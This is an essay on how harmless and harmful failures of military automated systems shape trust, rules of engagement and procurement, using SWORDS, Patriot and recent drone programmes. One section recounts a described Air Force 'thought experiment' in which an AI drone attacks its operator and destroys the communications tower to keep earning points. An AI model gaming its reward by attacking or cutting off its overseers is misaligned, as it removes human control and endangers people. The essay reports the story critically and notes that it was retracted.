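The risk from a drone that has not failed has risen about 25-fold, so it is reasonable to distrust the whole fleet until someone finds the cause. The risk for each of the other drones drops to 0.1 per cent if engineers trace the failure to a bad part and rule out a shared defect, but rises to 10 per cent if they find a shared defect. In either case, the drone that failed will keep failing on 10 per cent of its missions until somebody repairs it.

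This calculation does not take injuries into account, which is the main reason to accept that a harmless failure can be as informative as a harmful one. But it assumes that failures from either cause are equally likely to injure someone. Suppose instead that a failure from the shared defect injures someone 30 per cent of the time and a failure from a bad part only 5 per cent. A harmless failure would then raise the probability of the shared defect to 43 per cent and a harmful one to 86 per cent, so it can be rational to react more strongly to a failure that injures someone.

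The result also depends on the system's record. If 50 drones of this type had each flown a mission without trouble before the failure, the probability of a shared defect afterwards would be only about 0.5 per cent. A single failure is therefore a good reason to doubt a new weapon, but not a good reason to doubt one with a long clean record. When six F-22s failed at the same moment, the timing was enough to implicate something the aircraft shared, even before anyone had read the code, because six separate bad parts would almost never fail together.

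### The armed robots in Iraq

The best-known harmless failure of a military robot involved SWORDS, a bomb-disposal robot fitted with a machine gun. The US Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007. They used no AI in today's sense. A soldier drove each one by remote control, and the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* explains that the robot fired only when the operator pressed a button after identifying a target on video.

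Robots of this type had moved without a command, but the accounts disagree about what moved and when.

- Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference in 2008 that the turret had moved on its own. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it", as Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported.
- The maker, Foster-Miller, counted three incidents, all before the robot's safety certification. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* lists the causes as a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. The company had dealt with the wire and the joint by double-soldering and adding redundant circuits.
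- Almost a decade later, Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, wrote that the chassis of one robot had moved by itself during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment.

The company's press release, quoted in the magazine Strange Horizons, attributes the third incident to a motor that shut down to prevent overheating. This differs slightly even from the account of the company's spokesperson.

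The Army did not let the robots patrol. Robert Quinn, a vice president of Foster-Miller, said that safety concerns made senior Army leaders uncomfortable about sending them on combat missions. The commander in Iraq had them weighed down with sandbags and used as fixed gun positions. Quinn asked why the Army did not simply put the gun on a tripod instead. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) reproduces a statement from the Army's robotics office, which said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat.

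The sandbags suggest that the commander was worried about the chassis, because they would stop a robot from rolling away but not stop its turret from swinging towards friendly troops. If the turret was the real problem, the restriction only partly addressed it.

The distrust may have been justified. Three incidents in a programme with so few robots suggest a common cause, although a loose wire and a cracked joint look like manufacturing faults in single robots, which would be no reason to doubt the others. Fahey pointed to the way the Army had developed SWORDS, under an "urgent needs" request and without the usual thorough engineering. A rushed design could leave every robot with weak connections, even if only one wire had come loose so far.

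The Army also had little to lose by being cautious. Suppose an armed robot moving by itself among soldiers does 100 times as much harm as leaving a working one parked. Then *D*/*M* is 0.01, and sending the robots out is better only if they behave correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The drones in the fleet example would have met that standard before the failure, at 99.8 per cent, but not afterwards, at 95 per cent.

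If the maker is right that all the incidents preceded the safety certification and that the repairs worked, the Army's leaders were probably still distrusting the robots because of a fault that no longer existed. But if a robot did move by itself in front of senior officers just before the deployment, they had good reason to doubt the repairs. The published record does not show which version is correct.

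It is also unclear how much the movements had to do with the restriction. *Gun-toting robots*, an article in the same magazine as Magnuson's reports, says they were only one of the reasons and that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated the robot. Strange Horizons cites an interview in which the programme's leaders admitted that commands had sometimes taken up to eight seconds to reach the robot. Engineers had changed the robot to ignore any command that arrived late. This is safer than obeying an old command, but in a city full of radio jammers it could leave an operator unable to move the robot.

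According to Quinn, the Army also had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop them without enough robots to train with. It had authorised 80 more but never sought the money for them, although the company claimed in a press release that the military had never planned to buy more than three. Soldiers therefore had little chance to see the robots work and perhaps come to distrust them less.

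### A withdrawal that never happened

Many people heard a different story about SWORDS after Popular Mechanics wrote in April 2008 that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The magazine linked this to Fahey's remark about a gun moving when it should not have. The blog opswarfare (2008), in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?*, preserves the original paragraph and the magazine's later clarification. Fahey had been answering an audience question at the conference, and had not said whether the gun moved before or after the robots reached Iraq.

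Other outlets made the story more dramatic. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* described the robots swivelling round to aim at American soldiers. Its tone was joking, but readers could easily miss that in a retelling. It also presented Fahey as saying that it could take 10 or 20 years to try again after what SWORDS had done. According to the clarification, he had been explaining that the Army was so careful because a really bad accident could set armed robots back that far.

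Within days, Fahey wrote in an email that SWORDS was still deployed, and Popular Mechanics called the withdrawal a "false online rumor" in an update quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. Popular Mechanics also complained that nobody had explained the remaining technical issues, which probably helped the rumour survive. European Security and Defence's *Rise of the Robot Warrior* (2021) still stated that the robots "were soon withdrawn", and dated their deployment to 2017.

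The rumour was wrong about the withdrawal but partly right about the loss of confidence. Anyone who believed it would have thought the Army had seen the robots threaten its own troops in combat, which would be much stronger evidence of danger than a wire that came loose in a test.

### A simulation that never took place

Reports of a failure can spread even if the failure never happened. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to Wood, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that scored points for destroying air-defence sites and lost out on points when its operator forbade an attack. In Hamilton's account, the drone attacked the operator, and when its instructions prohibited that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

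The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then explained that he had been describing a thought experiment, and added that the Air Force did not need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". By then news outlets around the world had repeated the story. Some critics of autonomous weapons said the story demonstrated the need for international law, even after they knew the simulation had not happened.

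The story is not evidence about reliability, because no drone had failed, so it would be a mistake to lower an estimate of *p* for an actual drone because of the supposed simulation. The thought experiment may still be useful to designers, since it illustrates how a machine can pursue its assigned goal in a way its users would never accept, but designers can learn that from the reasoning alone.

There are no measurements of operators' trust before and after the robot rumour or the drone story. Both are good evidence that accounts of failures spread faster than corrections, and Fahey's remark is first-hand evidence that people near the SWORDS programme lost confidence in it. There is little evidence of how hearsay affects the people who would use a weapon, beyond models in which teammates pass their trust on to one another. Soldiers may discount a headline that contradicts their own experience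 but believe one about a system they have never used.

### Does use fall when trust does?

Whether a machine has killed people is evidently a poor guide to whether a military will keep using it. SWORDS hurt nobody, yet the Army kept it behind sandbags. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, killed 30 people in test flights but was in active service by 2008. Strange Horizons also reports that an early Predator drone suffered a major malfunction over the Balkans and nearly crashed into a primary school, apparently without reducing the military's enthusiasm for it.

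One plausible reason is that the robots were easier to replace. A tripod could do most of what a robot behind sandbags did, while no other aircraft could do quite what the Osprey did. Money and careers may also matter, since cancelling a large aircraft programme is much harder than leaving three robots parked. If so, users are more likely to abandon small, cheap systems after a harmless failure, however reliable those systems are.

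The Navy's drone boats are a less clear case. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the pause, and one unnamed person blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

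The accidents may not have caused the pause that followed them, because doubts about the programme were older. In April the Navy published a post celebrating the control software, and a senior Pentagon official replied by predicting changes in the programme's future. Around the time of the collision, the deputy defence secretary questioned whether the Navy's autonomous boats were worth their cost. The Pentagon also did not give up on drone boats in general. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, and Congress had just approved almost $5 billion for autonomous systems at sea. If the accidents did lead to the pause, the Pentagon lost trust only in one supplier of one component, a response as specific as Lee and See recommend.

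### Heat and short flights in the Mojave

A US Army exercise in July 2026 provides the most detailed recent evidence of what soldiers do with equipment that keeps failing harmlessly. Project Convergence Capstone 6 brought nearly 10,000 American and allied troops to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, to test more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit against a trained opposing force. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026), the temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius and the batteries in drones and robots performed poorly.

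A sergeant who flew Anduril's Bolt-M, a small drone that explodes on its target, said that it overheated if he let it hover too long. Soldiers laid iced T-shirts over hot equipment. Other drones lost their radio links behind ridges. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), which draws on four days of interviews, reports that several soldiers flew their drones much shorter distances than the makers advertised. The sergeant had flown the Bolt-M less than half its listed range of more than 12 miles.

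DefenseScoop attributes the short flights to airspace restrictions. The drones shared the sky with the division's other aircraft and could fly only in limited windows, so soldiers chose to make more flights over shorter distances. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval, reported that soldiers used at most half of the drones' flight time to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft. The fear of losing a drone does involve trust, but the airspace rules would have kept the flights short even if every soldier had trusted the drones completely.

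Most of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed kept using the drones. They learned to keep the Bolt-M moving, to fly above the range of enemy jammers and to carry the antenna up a hill when the signal dropped. One platoon, down to a single armoured vehicle, used a drone to "destroy" passing enemy vehicles without revealing its own position. Scouts considered leaving a marksman's rifle behind because a drone could do its job, but they kept carrying heavy anti-tank missiles. They relied on the drones for some tasks and kept a substitute for others, much as users would if their trust matched the drones' reliability.

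Soldiers and manufacturers sometimes disagreed about whether a machine had failed. One soldier reported a 30-second lag with a drone called the Rogue 1. A spokesman for its manufacturer, Teledyne, called the claim "suspect" and said soldiers had received very little training. The division had kept the companies' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. This made the exercise more realistic but made it harder to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake. Army evaluators could compare soldiers' complaints about the command network with the system's logs.

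Most of the reported trouble involved batteries, cooling and radio links, and none of it is known to have come from a trained model. Yet Minval's summary reported that American AI systems had proved unable to fight, so someone who read only that summary would probably blame the AI for problems such as a hot battery. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which summarises the same Wall Street Journal report, also includes successes. For example, military officials claimed that shared data had cut the time for planning missions and briefing troops by two-thirds. The division's commander, quoted in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), said that the shared picture of where friendly and enemy forces were was what had really worked.

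### Tests are supposed to produce failures

Many of these failures happened in tests, and Wood objects to treating test failures as a reason for alarm. Wood argues that if every setback leads to calls for cancellation, engineers will reveal fewer mistakes without making fewer. The makers of the F-22 could have hidden their error by not flying the aircraft across the International Date Line until a war required it.

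The Army has made a similar case for its own exercises. At the first Project Convergence, in 2020, long-range shells sometimes landed beside their targets without exploding. Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) reports that Army leaders wanted to be willing to try new technology and even fail publicly. In 2026 Alex Miller, the Army chief of staff's technology adviser, said the Mojave exercise had let the Army check companies' claims about their products.

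Failing a hard test is weaker evidence that a design is unsound. Suppose a sound design fails a severe desert trial 60 per cent of the time and an unsound one fails it 90 per cent of the time. If a commander initially thinks the design is equally likely to be sound or unsound, a failure raises the probability that it is unsound only from 50 to 60 per cent. A pass lowers that probability from 50 to 20 per cent, so the commander learns more from a pass than from a failure.

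The objection is weaker when the failure happens in a demonstration. Reuters says the test in which the drone boats collided was meant to showcase the Pentagon's best boats. The robot that supposedly moved by itself in front of senior officers was also there to impress them. Staff choose the conditions of a demonstration so that the machine will work, so a failure under those conditions is stronger evidence against the design than a failure in a trial meant to break it.

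The objection also applies more to a design's future than to the machine a soldier has today. It is a good reason not to cancel the Bolt-M. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the hardware, software and procedures. Until those changes arrive, soldiers in the same heat should expect the drone to overheat again, and they are right to trust it less in those conditions, even though the test served its purpose.

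### When people count a near miss as a success

Research on near misses suggests the opposite danger, that trust may not fall when it should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not, because the danger felt smaller to them.

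If operators react in the same way, a harmless failure sometimes raises their trust. In the trust-updating model, the inexperienced operator's trust fell from 0.80 to 0.62 after one failure. If the operator had counted the same event as a success, that trust would have risen to 0.82.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. This may explain why the findings do not fit every military case. The false missile warnings of 1980 led NORAD to add checks, perhaps because bomber crews starting their engines looked so much like the beginning of a war.

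These experiments concern managers and natural hazards such as hurricanes, so how often military operators mistake a near miss for a success is unknown. A crew that sees its own gun turn without a command probably won't make this mistake. It seems more likely when the failure is less visible or the crew learns of it from a report. If an officer writes only that a robot moved and nobody got hurt, readers can't judge how close it came to an accident, because they don't know how close the nearest soldier was standing.

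## How failures change doctrine and rules for use

When a crew distrusts a system, the effect is limited to the one machine they operate. The distrust becomes institutional when someone changes how other people may use the system, including people who have never seen it fail. The change can take five forms, which differ in who makes them and how hard they are to undo.

| Form | Who makes the change | Example | What undoes it |
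|---|---|---|---|
| Informal workaround | The crew | Sailors switch off a touch screen that moves the rudder by accident | The crew drops the habit or leaves |
| Local order | A commander in the field | A commander weighs armed robots down with sandbags | A new order |
| Rules of engagement | The headquarters that controls the use of force | Batteries may fire only with permission from above | The headquarters accepts the risk of lifting the rule |
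| Doctrine | Staffs and schools that write principles for the whole force | Manuals tell users to check the machine's output against another source | A formal revision, often years later |
| Procurement | Officials who buy and modify equipment | Engineers add a control that requires the operator's consent, or officials pause a contract | New money and a new contract |

These changes need not come in this order, and one failure can prompt several at once. Workarounds often come first, because a crew may not need permission to use a system more cautiously. They tend to address the specific failure, since the crew saw what went wrong, but nobody tests them and replacement crew members may never hear of them. A rule from headquarters reaches every unit at once, including units whose equipment works. It may stay in force after the fault is fixed, because officers risk blame for the next accident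 if they lift it too soon and risk little by leaving it in place.

The US Army's Patriot batteries went through almost the whole sequence after they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot followed hand-written rules and did not use AI in today's sense.

### How trust grew after 1991

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft, and its rules handled unusual cases badly. So when the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

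This changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic because a Scud arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Patriots shot none down. In Hawley's words, the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and came to rely on the automatic mode.

The evidence did not justify so much confidence. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and the clock error at Dhahran had just contributed to 28 deaths. The Army seems to have treated the close calls as successes, much as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

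*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, describes a Patriot culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". A series of tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, but engineers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not hear about it in training. The Army meanwhile cut training and put less experienced people at the controls.

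Most of this account comes from Hawley, the Army psychologist who tested Patriot's early control panel. He warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in having been right. But he quotes similar criticisms from the Army's board of inquiry and from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a pair of British Tornado jets were descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery classified one of them as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, describes several conditions that combined to cause this:

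- The classification rules covered missile types from around the world, not just those in Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched one of the profiles.
- The Tornado probably did not answer the encrypted query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one.
- The battery's digital communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see what other units knew about the airspace.
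- The rules of engagement still allowed this isolated battery to fire at anything it identified as hostile.

Hawley's 2007 report says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while The Cove says they had about a minute. The longer figure has better support because it also appears in the British inquiry, as quoted in *Machine Failing*, although the two figures may measure different intervals. According to The Cove, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it kept descending if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile aimed at their radar, and nobody had taught them to recognise a false alarm.

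Some remedies were narrow. Procedures for checking the identification equipment before take-off changed almost at once, which addressed one cause of the accident without restricting any Patriot battery.

### Launchers on standby

Distrust also spread to people who had never operated a Patriot. Pilots complained that Patriot radars regularly locked on to their aircraft, which can mean a missile is about to be launched. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft. The missile hit the battery's radar but injured nobody. *Machine Failing* quotes another pilot's reaction: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

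As their own precaution, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could track a threat without firing at it. Hawley writes that commanders "apparently" wanted a "second look" before a shot. Semi-automatic mode was too slow against ballistic missiles, and standby seemed to combine a computer's speed with a human decision.

About a week after the F-16 incident, a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce such "ghost tracks". What happened next, in Hawley's reconstruction, was this:

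1. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for a shot, not to take one.
2. The batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it.
3. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired at the false track.
4. The missile carried its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

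The same order had different effects in the two modes.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No shot is possible | The system fires only if an operator authorises it |
| **Automatic mode** | No shot is possible | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, the order "ready" only prepared the launchers, but in automatic mode with a threat on the screen, it was in effect an order to fire. The workaround had turned the switch for preparing launchers into a safety catch, and the wording of the order did not indicate this new function.

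The workaround did not necessarily make Patriot more dangerous overall. Had the launchers been ready all along, the system could have fired at the same ghost track without any order. Suppose that 100 ghost tracks appear with launchers ready, and that operators, knowing the system will fire unless they intervene, stop 40 of the shots. The system then fires 60 missiles. Now suppose that the launchers are on standby, that the director orders them ready for only 20 of the 100 tracks, and that operators, expecting a further decision before launch, stop only 2 of the shots. The system then fires 18 missiles. In this invented example, the workaround prevents most of the mistaken shots, but all 18 that remain follow an order from a director who did not mean to fire, a kind of mistake that could not have happened before the workaround.

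Hawley's accounts differ on when the practice began and who wanted it. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says that it became standard in some units after the two shootdowns and that crews wanted the second look. His 2017 account says that commanders wanted it and dates the decision to the days after the Tornado shootdown. The later account is more specific about the sequence, and both could be true if the practice started after the first shootdown and spread after the second. It is uncertain whether the practice began as a workaround or a local order. If it was a workaround, a tactical director at headquarters could more easily have misunderstood how the batteries had set their equipment.

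An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he attributes the recommendation to hindsight. He also doubts that the crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

### Out of the fight

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could fire only with specific approval from the controlling Air Force headquarters, and a ballistic missile would often arrive before that approval did. According to Hawley, the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No Patriot fired again in that phase of the war and, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

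Judging whether the ban was excessive requires a count of Patriot's mistakes, and the published counts differ. Hawley lists 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. The extra incident is probably the F-16, since adding it to both of Hawley's numbers gives those totals. But only the aircraft fired in that incident, so Hawley's count better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, while the larger count better reflects how often Patriots and friendly aircraft endangered each other.

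Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. This rate reflects the risk to a pilot, which neither percentage measures.

The ban looks too broad when the engagements are separated by how the system classified the targets. Nine of the ten shots at targets classified as ballistic missiles were correct, and the only shot at a target classified as an anti-radiation missile was wrong. By the rule used earlier, with *p* at 0.9, firing at ballistic-missile tracks is the better policy if letting a real missile through does more than a ninth as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran did that much harm, though most Scuds do far less. A narrower order could have let batteries keep firing at ballistic-missile tracks while requiring permission for everything else.

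But that order would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down by a missile fired at a supposed ballistic missile. Ten shots are also very little evidence, and *p* was probably falling. If Iraq was running out of missiles while the radars kept producing ghost tracks, a growing share of the alarms would have been false. The Air Force also had to act before engineers had explained the second shootdown. For these reasons, a temporary ban on all 63 deployed U.S. batteries was defensible.

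The ban is harder to defend as a permanent rule. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, although the Army had changed Patriot's controls, software and command structure by then. He does not report whether the Air Force had reviewed the rule after those changes, so it may have continued for good reasons or only because nobody wanted to lift it.

### What the Army changed afterwards

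In 2004 the commander of the Army's air-defence school, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory replied that engineers had automated whatever they could without working out what was left for people to do, and that crews had then trusted the automation too much. The team recommended giving operators more effective control and developing more expert crews.

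The Army did more about the first recommendation than the second. Engineers replaced the standby workaround with a built-in setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal, this had the same effect as standby "but without the downside". Because consent was now a separate step, operators could no longer give it by accident while preparing a launcher.

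The Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement safely, so it also tried out a larger control centre at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. The centre was meant to give those deciding whether to fire a better picture of the airspace, but it had to do so within the few seconds available against a ballistic missile.

Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. But training got hardly any longer, and the Army kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course built on *deliberate practice*, in which trainees repeatedly work on difficult cases with feedback. The results were good, and units became able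 to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

A 2006 test of new Patriot software gave an early indication of how far these reforms had progressed. Engineers had written the software to correct many of the faults of 2003, but Hawley reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the training standard provided, yet the request to release it mostly left out the human problems. The trouble was partly due to the test unit's inadequate training, so the test is weak evidence of how crews with proper training would have performed.

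The rules and controls were easier to change than the training, and they changed faster. A headquarters can change a rule in a day, and once engineers have built a software setting, it reaches every battery. To give each crew several years of experience, the Army would have had to change how it assigns and promotes people for the sake of one weapon. As a result, the Army had written distrust of Patriot into its rules, but its crews still lacked some of the skill needed to tell a correct classification from a wrong one.

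### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Patriot case suggests that failures make rules more cautious. More recent evidence from American doctrine on AI is mixed.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure that all the American services use to decide what to strike. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

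Supervisory control means that AI acts while a human monitors it, as Patriot crews did in automatic mode. Hawley's main conclusion from 35 years with Patriot was that people are very bad at this. They lose track of the situation while nothing happens, then have only seconds to catch up. The doctrine, however, describes a future arrangement rather than authorizing one now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

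The same document warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. Bloomberg found that the document acknowledges the need for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them.

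It is unclear whether the Minab school strike, which happened at most about two months earlier, influenced these passages. The revision includes new material on reducing civilian harm, and some Central Command staff had reportedly relied too heavily on Maven. But the Joint Staff described the revision as the result of a process lasting several years, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it reflected the war with Iran. Outsiders also cannot compare it with the September 2024 edition, since the only public version dates from 2018. The warning about over-reliance may be a reaction to recent failures or a holdover from an older text.

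The doctrine shows that a military can become more cautious in its language and more ambitious in its plans at the same time. With Patriot, by contrast, distrust focused on one weapon that had killed friendly airmen. The doctrine applies to every service and has to cover systems that do not exist yet. Its drafters were evidently thinking at least as much about faster enemies as about past failures.

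### A deadline and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and so whether the rules became looser or stricter.

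The order leaves the direction of the revision open. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable. But according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum as a whole tells the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk a rapid update could pose to American and allied troops. He asked what would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders might struggle to judge a new version's effect even after reading it.

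The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A force can therefore become more or less cautious without changing its written policy.

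Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has advertised them with an operator who only supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. Distrust may explain this extra control, but so may law or a technical limit, and the published account does not establish which.

Procurement is moving faster than policy. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy and supply drones and robots for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want a proposed commander's name sent to the president by 7 January and the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorisation in law. The National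 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under an existing statute by notifying Congress, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second view seems more persuasive because the article cites the statute and a precedent, the re-establishment of Space Command in 2019.

The planners have promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If they keep to this, a drone that loses soldiers' trust for good reason should also lose its funding, which rarely happened under older arrangements. However, a Senate committee's version of the command would have its own authority over operational tests. This would create a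 conflict of interest, because the organisation responsible for spreading autonomous systems would also judge whether they work.

### Use and trust in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience may suggest that need outweighs lost trust. Its forces lacked armour and aircraft and turned to cheap drones, which account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties by one estimate reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Units that depend on drones this heavily can hardly give them up whenever one fails.

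But heavy use is poor evidence of trust. If missing a chance to stop an assault does ten times as much harm as wasting a drone, then *D*/*M* is 10, and launching is better whenever the drone has more than about a 9 per cent chance of success. A crew that expects four drones in five to fail should still launch them. It would use its drones just as much as a crew that fully trusted them, and only asking the crew, or watching what else it prepares, would reveal the difference.

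Troops may stop using a failing weapon even when they need it. Ukrainian crews largely gave up the jammed Excalibur shells although they were short of ammunition. As with the SWORDS robots, having a substitute probably mattered.

A unit can also limit the tasks it gives a machine. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones' software could adjust the flight path if the radio link failed, pick out targets within the group and set off the charge on impact. The software thus handled the tasks that a person could not do without a link, while people kept the most important choice. This division of tasks is consistent with specific trust in Lee and See's sense, but it could equally reflect what the software was able to do.

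### Too much caution, or too little

These cases support two opposite criticisms of how armed forces react to failure. The first is that they overreact and waste useful systems. Patriot lost its authority to fire after a few mistakes, and similar limits remained for well over a decade. Hawley, despite his criticism of the Army, accepts that operators can also trust automation too little. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking every shot will be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. If a drone needs an operator's consent to attack, an enemy can also prevent the attack by jamming the link.

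Some critics argue that pressure to adopt a system can silence people with good reason to doubt it. This happened with the Patriot missile system before 2003. Crews learned to trust it without question, and officials dismissed bad test results as training problems that somebody would fix later.

In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive had argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The Pentagon could fairly reply that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use force lawfully, but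 only tests in realistic conditions can settle whether the technology is reliable enough.

The memo on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how hard it can be to tell sensible urgency from harmful pressure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo speeds up approvals but doesn't change the rules for using the weapons.

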